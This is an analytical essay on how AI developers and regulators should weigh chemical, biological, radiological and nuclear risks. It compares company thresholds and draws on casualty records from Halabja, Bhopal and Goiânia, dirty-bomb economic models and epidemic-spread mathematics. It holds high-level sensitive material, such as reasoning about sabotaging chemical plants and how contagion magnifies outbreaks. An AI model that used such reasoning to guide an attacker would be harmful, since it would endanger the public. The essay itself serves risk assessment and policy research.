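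In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that biological attacks are hard to defend against and calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But he also writes that much of the same reasoning applies to cyber attacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology. The essay therefore supports giving biology priority more than it supports leaving the other domains out.

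The argument from spread doesn't apply to all biological agents either. Anthrax and ricin aren't contagious, so a policy based only on spread would separate contagious agents from all other threats, including other biological ones. Anthropic also places AI-assisted biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios, and notes in a footnote that people within the company debate how large the risk is and how well they can estimate it.

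### Too much attention to biology

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, agree that engineering a pandemic has become easier. They begin with a 2023 briefing for US officials by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, who brought a sealed container of test tubes to a building next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson are glad that companies took such warnings seriously, but they think the field now plans mainly for a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects other attackers and other weapons.

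They say that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". These attackers may have staff, money and laboratories, so they may want different help from a model. An individual might need an explanation of basic laboratory work, while a state programme might want to know how to get around export controls or hide its purchases. A developer that tests only whether its model can guide a novice would learn little about whether it can help these attackers.

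Hersman and Nelson also reject using pandemic risk as a proxy for other risks. Making a chemical weapon, an improvised explosive or a non-contagious biological agent involves different technical steps from making a contagious virus, so they want separate tests. This directly challenges OpenAI's practice of using biological tests to rate chemical ability. Their concern extends to explosives, which are outside CBRN, and to some biological agents, since a test about pandemic viruses covers anthrax as poorly as it covers sarin.

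*It's time we took chem out of chem-bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a chemist who has worked on AI evaluations, explains that the danger in chemistry can depend on the scale of production and the reaction conditions as well as on the substance. A test that asks about 500 dangerous chemicals might show that a model recognises them, without showing whether it could find out why a process had failed. The chemist worries that people trained in biology will fill their tests with questions about pathogens and overlook such abilities, but still sees value in "chem-bio" as an umbrella term because the two fields can share much of their testing infrastructure.

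The industry's publications support part of the complaint. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds found that members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Several companies also had thresholds for experts or state programmes, but members hadn't agreed on those. The brief dealt only with biology, so it doesn't show how much the members were doing about chemistry. In July 2026 the Forum published another brief, on specialised biological tools. Some government policy also emphasised biology. Peppin et al. (2025) note that a US executive order, since rescinded, named biological threats as a focus for testing. The order also set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

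Hersman and Nelson also want companies to give more weight to attacks that are more probable than a pandemic and could still kill many people and devastate communities. *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly argues that AI tools make the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". It adds that regulators' lists of harmful substances can't keep up with tools that find unlisted equivalents. Even a slight increase in the chance that small attacks succeed could matter if they are much more common than large ones.

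Hersman and Nelson also suggest that someone who asks a model about a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. This is plausible but not established, since they give no example of an attacker who progressed this way. If they are right, a company that cares only about pandemics should still monitor chemical requests for early warnings, though it wouldn't necessarily have to block as many of them as it does in biology.

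A commenter on the chemist's post replied that a biological attack could become a global pandemic and that no chemical attack seemed capable of comparable harm. The chemist agreed that pathogens can multiply while most chemical threats are limited by the amount produced and released, but said the case for separate tests didn't depend on the worst cases being equal. A company can accept both points by testing chemistry properly and reserving its strictest safeguards for contagious agents. It has to cut biological work only if a fixed budget must cover the extra chemical work. Hersman and Nelson call for a "fundamental rebalancing" but propose no cuts to pandemic work.

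### Different instruments

The last position is that precaution isn't a single quantity, so it makes little sense to ask which domain should have more of it. Governments limit nuclear weapons by guarding fissile material, controlling exports and keeping designs secret, while defence against a contagious disease depends more on laboratories, suppliers and public health. The full argument is a reconstruction, but several organisations have made parts of it.

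In June 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* objected to a category called "CBRN Information" in draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The Center considered the category too broad because it would include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature and is also a known weapon. The draft's phrase "dangerous biological materials" could include a laboratory chemical that causes severe allergic reactions. The Center also considered the category too narrow because it would miss an AI system that could make a pathogen by running laboratory robots, without giving anyone information. It wanted NIST to assess capabilities instead of information, separate the four domains, or do both.

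The Center separated the risks because each calls for different action. It said AI tools for biological design were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear design tools weren't arriving at the same pace or scale. It also advised organisations with limited resources to begin with the biological risks that could start a pandemic, so its comment supports giving biology priority as well as using separate instruments. The Center notes in a footnote that the comment's authors are experts in biological risk and take no position on the threats in the other three domains. The comment is therefore stronger evidence about biology than about what nuclear or chemical risk requires.

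Even biological risk may need more than one kind of policy. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion in which some participants worried that chatbots could give more people access to biological knowledge, while others focused on specialised tools that could make experts more dangerous. The Federation concluded that the two trends complicate the "one-size-fits-all" governance usual for weapons of mass destruction. Screening a chatbot's users does little to reduce the risk from a specialised design tool that anyone can download.

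Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for separate treatment, because the government holds information that developers need for testing. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives the sensitivity of that information as the company's reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In a longer account, Anthropic explains that the partners tested their nuclear classifier with artificial cases because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

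This arrangement gives up some of the openness that makes a shared standard attractive. Anthropic also kept the results of a 2024 pilot with the NNSA private, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), so an outside auditor couldn't have compared them with the company's published biological results. Government testers may judge nuclear risk better than a company would, but the public has to take their judgements on trust.

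Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that US law on nuclear secrets may already apply to AI models. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and give smaller developers, not just the largest companies, a way to have their models evaluated. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if models can piece together nuclear secrets from public sources, and suggest that governments may need to concentrate on later stages of weapons development. On that view, strict refusals could make models seem safe when the real protection comes from controls on materials and equipment.

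This position is weakest on radiological weapons. Radioactive sources have ordinary medical and industrial uses, so controls designed for fissile material don't settle how an AI company should treat those sources. Developers also can't leave every decision to governments. If a government test gives an unclear result, someone still has to decide how cautious to be about releasing the model. Separate instruments can change who decides and what evidence they use, but the decision still needs a burden of proof.

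### Where the views disagree about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give a tiny chance of a vast disaster. Much of the rest depends on questions of fact:

1. How many people have chemical and radiological attacks killed, and how does that record compare with the harm thresholds in laws and company policies?
2. How much does contagion increase the worst case, and which biological agents does this apply to?
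3. What explains the results that Aum Shinrikyo got from its chemical and biological programmes?
4. Have material barriers fallen further in biology than in the other domains, and how well do controls and medical defences limit the harm in each?
5. Are states the most likely users of AI help with nuclear weapons, or could smaller groups use it too?
6. Do nuclear secrecy laws fill the gap left by developers' safeguards, or do they make the risk harder to assess?
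7. How much do models help attackers in each domain, and do biological tests reveal anything about chemical ability?
8. Could frequent small attacks cause as much expected harm as rare large ones?
9. How much legitimate work in science, medicine and industry do refusals prevent in each domain?

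## The casualty record of chemical and radiological attacks

People who want biological risk treated separately often assume that a chemical or radiological attack can do only limited damage. The record of deaths mostly supports them. Governments have killed thousands of people in a day with chemical weapons, but terrorists and insurgents have never come close, and their recorded radiological attacks since 1990 have killed nobody. The record is less reassuring about industrial chemicals and the cost of contamination.

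### Deaths and injuries so far

*Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review, reports that armies used about 125,000 tons of chemical agents in the First World War, killing about 90,000 people and injuring another 1.3 million. *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* puts the deaths slightly higher, at 100,000 troops. Either figure is about 1% of the soldiers who died in the war. Gas worked best as a surprise, and it became less effective once the British and French gave their troops protection against it after Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915.

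Chemical weapons caused fewer casualties in later wars. Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues (2025), in *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, estimate that Japan's chemical attacks in China between 1937 and 1945 killed at least 10,000 people and injured at least 72,000. The deadliest single attack of recent decades was Iraq's on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. Estimates of the death toll range from 3,200 to 5,000, and *Health perspectives among Halabja's civilian survivors of sulfur mustard exposure* reports that 5,000 people died immediately. It also cites an unpublished report by the Kurdish regional government, which had registered about 6,000 mustard gas survivors across the region who still had several health problems.

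Estimates of deaths from chemical attacks in Syria vary more. The government's sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013 killed between 281 and 1,729 people. *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* reports that the government's attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed at least 83 people, including 28 children. Other counts reach 100 or more.

Non-state groups have killed far fewer people. Honeyman and colleagues count 15 chlorine attacks by insurgents in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, which killed 115 people and injured more than 850. The insurgents combined the chlorine with vehicle bombs, so the explosions probably caused some of the deaths. The deadliest attack, on a market in Abu Sayda in May 2007, killed between 32 and 45 people.

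The OPCW and US officials have confirmed that the Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq between 2015 and 2017, but there is no agreed casualty total. One attack in August 2015 affected about 60 Kurdish fighters, four of them seriously. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* reports a much larger figure of 1,500 people injured in a mustard gas attack at Kirkuk in 2016. It doesn't name the attacker, although the Islamic State was fighting in the area at the time.

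The widest count of non-state attacks is in Tin, Cheng and colleagues' *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which uses a University of Maryland database of events from 1990 to 2020. That period includes Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo. Chemical agents killed 965 people in those 31 years, biological agents killed 19, and radiological and nuclear events killed none.

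In the table, a range means that published estimates conflict.

| Event | Attacker | Deaths | Injuries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | States | 90,000–100,000 | 1.3 million | *Trauma-toxicology*; *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* |
| China, 1937–45 | State (Japan) | At least 10,000 | At least 72,000 | Honeyman and colleagues |
| Halabja, 1988 | State (Iraq) | 3,200–5,000 | 7,000–10,000 | *Health perspectives among Halabja’s civilian survivors of sulfur mustard exposure* for the higher death toll; other published estimates |
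| Ghouta, 2013 | State (Syria) | 281–1,729 | About 3,600 patients at three hospitals | Range of published estimates |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | State (Syria) | 83 to more than 100 | 293–541 | *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* for the lower figures; other published estimates |
| Chlorine attacks in Iraq, 2006–07 | Insurgents | 115 | More than 850 | Honeyman and colleagues |
| Islamic State in Iraq, 2015–17 | Non-state group | No agreed total | No agreed total; 1,500 at Kirkuk in 2016, if the group was responsible | *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* |
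| All recorded non-state chemical events, 1990–2020 | Non-state groups and individuals | 965 | 7,540 | Tin and colleagues |
| All recorded non-state radiological events, 1990–2020 | Non-state groups and individuals | 0 | 50 | Tin and colleagues |

The attacks on Halabja, Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun all met California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Only Halabja clearly exceeded 1,000 deaths, the threshold for a catastrophic event in the UK's National Risk Register, though Ghouta did too on the higher estimates. By contrast, all the non-state chemical attacks in the database together killed just under 1,000 people.

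The database relies on public sources, so it probably misses events in countries with little free press, and it leaves out poisonings with no ideological motive. It also includes plots and threats, which lower the average to about two deaths per chemical event. An attacker who releases a chemical may kill considerably more people than that.

### Why chemical harm has a limit

Chemical harm is arguably bounded because an attacker releases a fixed quantity, which doesn't multiply afterwards. As the cloud spreads, it thins out, so people farther away breathe in less, and beyond some distance hardly anyone gets a fatal dose. The chemical also evaporates, settles or breaks down, which protects most people who arrive later.

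The number of deaths from a chemical attack is the number of people the chemical reaches multiplied by the share who receive a fatal dose. If a release reaches 2,000 people and 5% of them get a fatal dose, 100 people die, and their deaths don't endanger anyone else. To kill 1,000, the attacker would need much more of the chemical or many more people within reach of it. With a contagious disease, the first 100 victims could infect others without any further effort by the attacker.

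Honeyman and colleagues counted at least 2.9 million deaths from chemical weapons across 121 incidents, from prehistory to 2023. Most of these deaths probably come from Nazi Germany's murder of Jews, Roma, disabled people and others with poison gas. The Nazi state could kill on that scale because it held its victims captive and went on killing for years. The limit on chemical harm thus depends on how many people an attacker can expose, and advice from an AI model wouldn't give a terrorist that kind of control over victims.

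The limit also applies more to the number of people harmed than to how long the harm lasts. Mustard gas can scar the lungs and cause cancer years after exposure. When Iraq bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with it in 1987, about 8,000 people were exposed and 130 died, but many of the survivors later developed serious lung, eye and skin problems. The attack killed slightly more people than the one on Khan Shaykhun, and probably left far more with lasting injuries.

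### Bhopal and attacks on chemical plants

The most serious challenge to the argument is an industrial accident. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant owned by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary leaked about 40 tons of toxic gas over Bhopal. According to *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk*, the gas drifted across a crowded working-class neighbourhood, and nobody warned the residents.

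Researchers still disagree about how many people died in the Bhopal disaster. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives 2,500 to 5,000, and *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* gives the highest figure, up to 30,000.

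The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because records are poor. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* explains that nobody measured people's exposure at the time, no organised programme tracked survivors' long-term health, and many of those exposed left the city for good. Death tolls may also leave out pregnancies lost to the gas. About half of the women in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried, and the stillbirth rate tripled.

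Bhopal also shows that tonnage is a poor guide to deaths. Armies in the First World War used about 1.4 tons of chemical agents for every person they killed. At Bhopal the ratio was between 4 and 16 kilograms per death, excluding later deaths, which makes the leak roughly 90 to 350 times as deadly for its weight. The comparison is crude, since the wartime figure covers many chemicals and includes shells that hit nobody. But most of the difference is probably because the soldiers expected gas and had masks, while the people exposed at Bhopal were families at home at night.

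Even so, the harm at Bhopal was limited. The gas spread about 7 kilometres from the plant, and *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* describes a model in which people in the worst-hit areas breathed concentrations at least 25 times as high as those in the least affected areas. More than half a million people may have been exposed, and even by the highest estimate, about 6% of them died. A disaster of this kind could far exceed a threshold of 1,000 deaths and still kill only a hundredth as many people as one that killed several million.

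The Bhopal gas leak, however, raises the possible death toll from the hundreds killed in a bad terrorist attack to thousands or tens of thousands. It also weakens a common reason for confidence, that a small group couldn't make enough of a chemical to kill on a large scale. A company was already storing 40 tons of poison at Bhopal, so an attacker would not have needed to make or transport it.

It is much less certain that saboteurs could cause another Bhopal. Tin and colleagues give no casualty figures for attacks on chemical plants and stores, though they note that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recognised such attacks as a serious threat and had security standards to address them. Other industrial accidents suggest that Bhopal was exceptional. *A screening tool to prioritize public health risk* lists 28 deaths from the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England. For the 1976 release at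 Seveso in Italy, it lists more than 5,700 evacuated residents and 447 cases of skin disease, but no human deaths.

Attacks on the nuclear industry are better documented. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* found 91 between 1970 and 2020, which killed 19 people. Most involved bombs, damage to facilities, or shootings. Nuclear sites are unusually well guarded, though, so their record is only weak evidence about chemical plants.

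Sabotage of a chemical plant doesn't fit AI developers' thresholds well. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help with creating chemical threats, and a saboteur wouldn't need to create anything, though gas released from the plant would still count as a chemical weapon under the OPCW's definition. If a model helped someone break into the plant's control system, OpenAI might classify that as a cybersecurity risk and never consider how many people the gas could kill.

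### Goiânia

The best evidence about radioactive contamination in a city also comes from an accident. In September 1987, two people in Goiânia, Brazil, took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, hoping to sell it for scrap. They broke open the capsule inside and sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look. Several families took fragments home, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin. Doctors and a local physicist didn't work out what had happened until more than two weeks after the theft.

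The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reports that four people died and another 16 needed hospital treatment. The authorities checked about 112,000 people for contamination and found it in 249. They also found significant contamination in 85 houses and moved 200 people out of 41 of them. The clean-up lasted until March 1988. Workers demolished seven homes and filled more than 275 lorries with waste.

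Some of that cost resulted from limits that officials chose. The IAEA says that, under political and public pressure, they initially set the limits for evacuation and access at about a tenth of the lowest levels that international guidance recommended. It attributes the large volume of waste directly to these strict limits. Fear also caused damage that clean-up could not prevent. Petterson (1988) found that the wholesale value of farm produce from the state of Goiás fell by half within two weeks of the announcement, although the main contaminated sites covered only about one square kilometre.

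A "dirty bomb" with the same amount of radioactive material might kill fewer people than the Goiânia accident did. The people who died there had handled the source or lived with it for days, whereas a bomb would scatter the material thinly, and everyone would know from the explosion that something was wrong. But an attacker could choose a busier and more valuable place, so the economic damage could be far greater.

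### Whether deaths are the right measure

US agencies have argued for years about how to count the harm from a dirty bomb. *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed two Sandia National Laboratories models of a dirty bomb in New York City. One modeled a large radioactive source and the other a considerably smaller one. Neither model predicted any immediate deaths from radiation. The model of the larger source predicted about $30 billion in economic damage and 1,500 deaths from the evacuation, and the model of the smaller source predicted $24 billion and 800 deaths.

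The estimate of evacuation deaths rests on an assumption drawn from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, when moving frail people out of their homes contributed to many deaths. GAO later put the number of evacuees at 195,000 in the first model and 102,000 in the second. Both models predict just under eight deaths per 1,000 evacuees, so the predicted death toll depends almost entirely on how many people leave. It might be lower if a city told more residents to stay indoors, and higher if panic led more of them to leave. Sandia modelled only single scenarios and gave no range of uncertainty. One expert GAO consulted thought the costs could be higher elsewhere, because New York has good emergency plans and modern buildings that are easier to clean.

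The smaller source caused about four-fifths of the economic damage of the larger one. This doesn't fit the bounded-harm argument, in which the damage depends heavily on the quantity released. Once there is enough contamination to force a district to evacuate, more contamination adds much less to the economic damage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sets US security rules for radioactive sources, counts only deaths and serious health effects from radiation. GAO's experts generally agreed that this leaves out the most likely harm, and one observed that it wouldn't even justify the NRC's existing rules for the largest sources. The NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* rejects the criticism, saying that GAO relied on "faulty assumptions" about the risk and ignored federal work to prevent such attacks and limit their effects. That is a fair objection to treating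 $30 billion as a forecast, but it doesn't explain why the NRC should ignore economic losses.

The dispute continued in 2024. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction both considered economic damage, while the NRC did not. The Homeland Security office thought a dirty bomb of any size was unlikely to cause direct casualties from radiation but could do severe economic harm. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that deaths and health effects from radiation remained its main concern. Even a small accident can be expensive. A 2019 leak at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle caused $156 million in damage and disrupted more than 80 research programmes, according to FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on “Dirty Bomb” Recommendations*.

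An AI company that counted only deaths from radiation would probably conclude, as the NRC's criterion implies, that dirty bombs hardly matter. Most thresholds in law and company policy avoid this by also counting financial losses. The modelled attacks would exceed California's $1 billion threshold for property damage at least 24 times over if all their costs counted, but it is unclear whether they would, since much of the modelled loss comes from lost business and relocation. Neither attack reaches OpenAI's much higher threshold for severe harm.

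California's two numbers also imply an exchange rate. If 50 deaths or serious injuries are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each is equivalent to $20 million, and a $30 billion attack is as bad as one that kills or seriously injures 1,500 people. Someone could reasonably reject that rate, because money can be replaced, unlike people, and a government can reduce the loss afterwards by setting sensible clean-up limits and explaining the risk honestly. But terrorists may choose a dirty bomb because it is disruptive, so a developer that ignores disruption will underrate the weapon.

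Counting only deaths also understates the harm from chemical attacks. In the database that Tin and colleagues used, about eight people were injured for each one who died. OpenAI's wording of California's threshold counts deaths but not injuries, so an attack like the one at Kirkuk would fall outside it unless the attack caused enough economic damage.

### Attackers with better help

The death toll from non-state chemical attacks has been low partly because many of the attackers were individuals or small groups with little training. Their failures don't show what they could have done with a patient expert advising them. If an AI model can provide that expertise, estimates of future casualties based on past attacks will be too low.

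Death tolls from state attacks give a rough idea of what more capable attackers can achieve, but they are probably too high a guide to what AI could add. Syria had an air force, military stocks and trained personnel when it attacked Khan Shaykhun, and it killed around 100 people. A model could help an attacker with knowledge but couldn't supply those resources. An attacker using AI might therefore get closer to a state's results without matching them, and the casualty figures can't show how much closer.

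Past attacks also used the chemicals available at the time. Tin and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers used AI to design, in less than six hours, new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Predicting that a molecule is toxic is still far from making a working weapon. A given amount of a more toxic chemical could kill more people, which would raise the limit on chemical harm but not remove it, because the chemical would still thin out in the air and wouldn't spread from person to person.

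The record of radiological attacks is too small to support firm conclusions. Tin and colleagues found no deaths in 57 events, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true chance of up to about 5% that such an event kills someone. The dirty-bomb models are more useful. They suggest that better technical advice would do little to increase radiation deaths, which would be close to zero anyway. Such advice could still make an attack more likely, and a single successful attack in a large city could cost tens of billions of dollars.

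## Contagion and the size of the worst case

A contagious agent, unlike a chemical, multiplies inside each person it infects, so the size of an outbreak can depend far more on how the disease spreads than on how much an attacker released. This is the main reason for treating biology separately from the other three domains, but it applies only to some biological agents.

### The reproduction number

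Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. *Confinement tonicity on epidemic spreading* explains that typical models predict an epidemic only when R is above 1 in a population where everyone is susceptible.

When R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1, each generation of cases tends to be smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. One case leads on average to R more, then R², and so on, for a total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is 2 cases, including the first, at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) call these outbreaks "stuttering chains" and estimate that monkeypox had an R of about 0.30 in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, so each infection that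 arrived from outside led to about 1.4 cases in total.

Above 1, the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short derivation of where it stops. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each of these people passes it on R times on average, so the average member of the population receives it Rz times. If this happens at random, the chance of escaping every time is e^(−Rz). That chance must equal the share of people who never catch the disease, 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

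z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value for z, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. With R = 2 and a first guess of z = 1, the right-hand side gives 0.86. Putting 0.86 back in gives 0.82, and further rounds settle at 0.80, so about 80% of people catch the disease. At R = 1.5, about 58% do.

The table applies both formulas to an attack that infects 100 people in a city of a million, assuming nothing then changes the course of the outbreak.

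| R | Share of the city infected | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not contagious) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 18% | About 180,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | About 580,000 |
| 2 | 80% | About 800,000 |

Raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the number of cases about 180-fold, whereas using a fifth more of a chemical would harm perhaps a fifth more people. An attacker who infects twice as many people at the start doubles the outbreak if R is below 1, much as with a poison, but makes little difference to its final size if R is above 1.

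The equation assumes a large population in which everyone is equally susceptible and mixes freely. In a real outbreak, frightened people stay at home, and governments close schools and trace contacts. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling suggesting that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to contain it. The figures in the lower half of the table therefore describe what a disease could do if nobody responded to it, and a real outbreak would probably infect fewer people.

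An R above 1 doesn't guarantee an epidemic, because a few people infect many others while most infect nobody. If transmission were as uneven as Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found for monkeypox, an outbreak with an R of 1.5 that began with one person would die out about four times in five. Contagious outbreaks therefore tend to be either very small or very large.

### A few epidemics cause most of the deaths

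Death tolls from past epidemics are just as lopsided. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed an estimated 137.5 million people, nearly two-fifths of the total.

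Cirillo and Taleb argue that the largest epidemics follow a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to 1/x^α. They estimate α at about 0.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is still about a quarter as likely. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more to the average than the one before. In a pure power law with α below 1, the average is infinite, but an epidemic can't kill more people than there are in the world. After correcting for this, Cirillo and Taleb put the average at 7 million deaths.

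Death tolls can vary this much even if diseases differ only moderately in how fast they spread. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that epidemic growth rates have no such extreme tail. Exponential growth turns moderate differences in these rates into large differences in outbreak size. An outbreak that doubles every seven days grows about 1,000-fold in ten weeks, while one that doubles every five days grows about 16,000-fold.

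Other researchers dispute the power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fit them equally well. The power law held up only for the 21 largest, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calculated the average toll of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, using different assumptions about the tail of the distribution. The averages ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, and the data could not show which was right. Corral also found that Cirillo and Taleb's correction gives an implausibly high probability to epidemics that kill almost everyone on Earth.

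This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the average epidemic. Typical epidemics are still not a fair guide to the danger, because a log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, which means that very large events are much more common than under a bell curve.

Marani and colleagues got a similar result with a different measure and a larger dataset. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population, for the 182 with good enough records. They found a power-law tail, in which an epidemic twice as intense is only about 40% less likely. Based on the rate at which epidemics have started since 2000, they expect one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 400 years and one as intense as COVID-19 about every 59 years.

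In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues instead simulated the coming year 100,000 times. About half of the simulated respiratory outbreaks were tiny, averaging 120 deaths. The 1.4% that killed more than 50 million people caused 68% of all the deaths.

In the same simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, while viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola killed 26,000. Ebola passes between people and kills many of those it infects, but it spreads by direct contact and has distinctive symptoms, so it is less likely to spread far. A rule based only on whether an agent is contagious would treat the two groups alike, although their average death tolls differ almost a hundredfold.

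Nearly all of this evidence concerns natural disease. Madhav and colleagues left deliberate release out of their model because including it would have required assumptions about what terrorists want and can do. The studies show how much harm a contagious agent can do once it is spreading, but not how likely anyone is to start an outbreak on purpose. They also show why a short record can mislead. When a few huge events cause most of the harm, most decades contain none of them, so an average over those decades underestimates the danger.

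### Biological attacks that did not spread

Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin don't pass from one victim to the next, so their R is effectively zero and they belong in the first row of the table.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news companies and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases, half in the lungs and half on the skin. Five of the 11 people with the lung form died, and nobody with the skin form did. The lung form's fatality rate of 45% was far higher than that of COVID-19, yet the outbreak stopped at 22 cases because patients didn't infect anyone else. The size of the worst case depends more on how well a disease spreads than on how deadly it is.

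Twenty of the 22 patients had handled possibly contaminated letters or had been at workplaces that processed or received such letters. More than half were mail handlers, who were presumably not the sender's targets, and investigators found spores in postal facilities along the letters' route. This pattern looks more like contamination with a poison than like an epidemic. The small number of cases isn't an upper limit for anthrax, because a wider release could expose many more people, but the attacker would have to reach every one of them.

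The largest biological attack in US history by number of victims was a food poisoning. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, hoping to keep local people from voting in a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that 751 people fell ill and none died. Salmonella can occasionally pass between people, and one patient gave birth to a baby who was severely ill with the infection, but most cases came from ten restaurants. Officials closed the town's salad bars on 25 September, and the outbreak was over by 10 October. Closing the source works when it causes nearly all the infections, but if the disease had had an R well above 1, patients would by then have been causing most of the new infections themselves.

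Neither the anthrax letters nor the salmonella attack would clearly meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The letters made only 22 people ill. The salmonella attack put 45 people in hospital, which would fall just short if a hospital stay counts as a serious injury. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun met the threshold. The two biological attacks therefore give little support to developers who justify extra precaution in biology by the size of the worst case.

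### The lack of a deliberate pandemic

Nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of terrorist attacks, and they note that such attacks usually cause fewer casualties than conventional weapons. Japan's Unit 731, a state programme with more than 10,000 employees, spread plague and cholera in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the casualties run from tens of thousands to 400,000, but no pandemic followed, and the unit's leaders were disappointed with their weapons. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the worst case is much harder to bring about than the epidemic equations suggest.

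That conclusion concerns only the likelihood of a deliberate pandemic, not its possible size, and it rests on a short record. By the same statistical rule of thumb used for the radiological attacks, 80 years without a deliberate pandemic are compatible with a chance of up to almost 4% a year. The true figure may be far lower, but the record can't rule out a risk as high as the 2–3% that Madhav and colleagues estimate for a natural pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. Past failures are also a weaker guide if attackers now have better help.

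*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates the chance of a far deadlier attack by extending the pattern of past ones. Earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggest that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If that pattern held at every scale, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. The paper rightly calls this extrapolation "naive". The curve pools chemical attacks with biological ones, though a chemical cloud could never kill that many people. Nearly all the attacks it is based on were also small, so it is hard to see how they could predict what a contagious virus would do.

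### Contagion as a danger to the attacker

A pandemic could kill the attacker's own family, soldiers or supporters, which should deter many potential attackers. The Rajneeshees wanted to run the county after the election, so a disease that spread through it and into their commune would not have served their aim. States have even more to lose. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, respiratory pandemics kill people in Sub-Saharan Africa at nearly five times the rate in the North Atlantic countries, after adjusting for age. An attacker from a poor country who wanted to punish a rich one would probably do more harm to poor countries.

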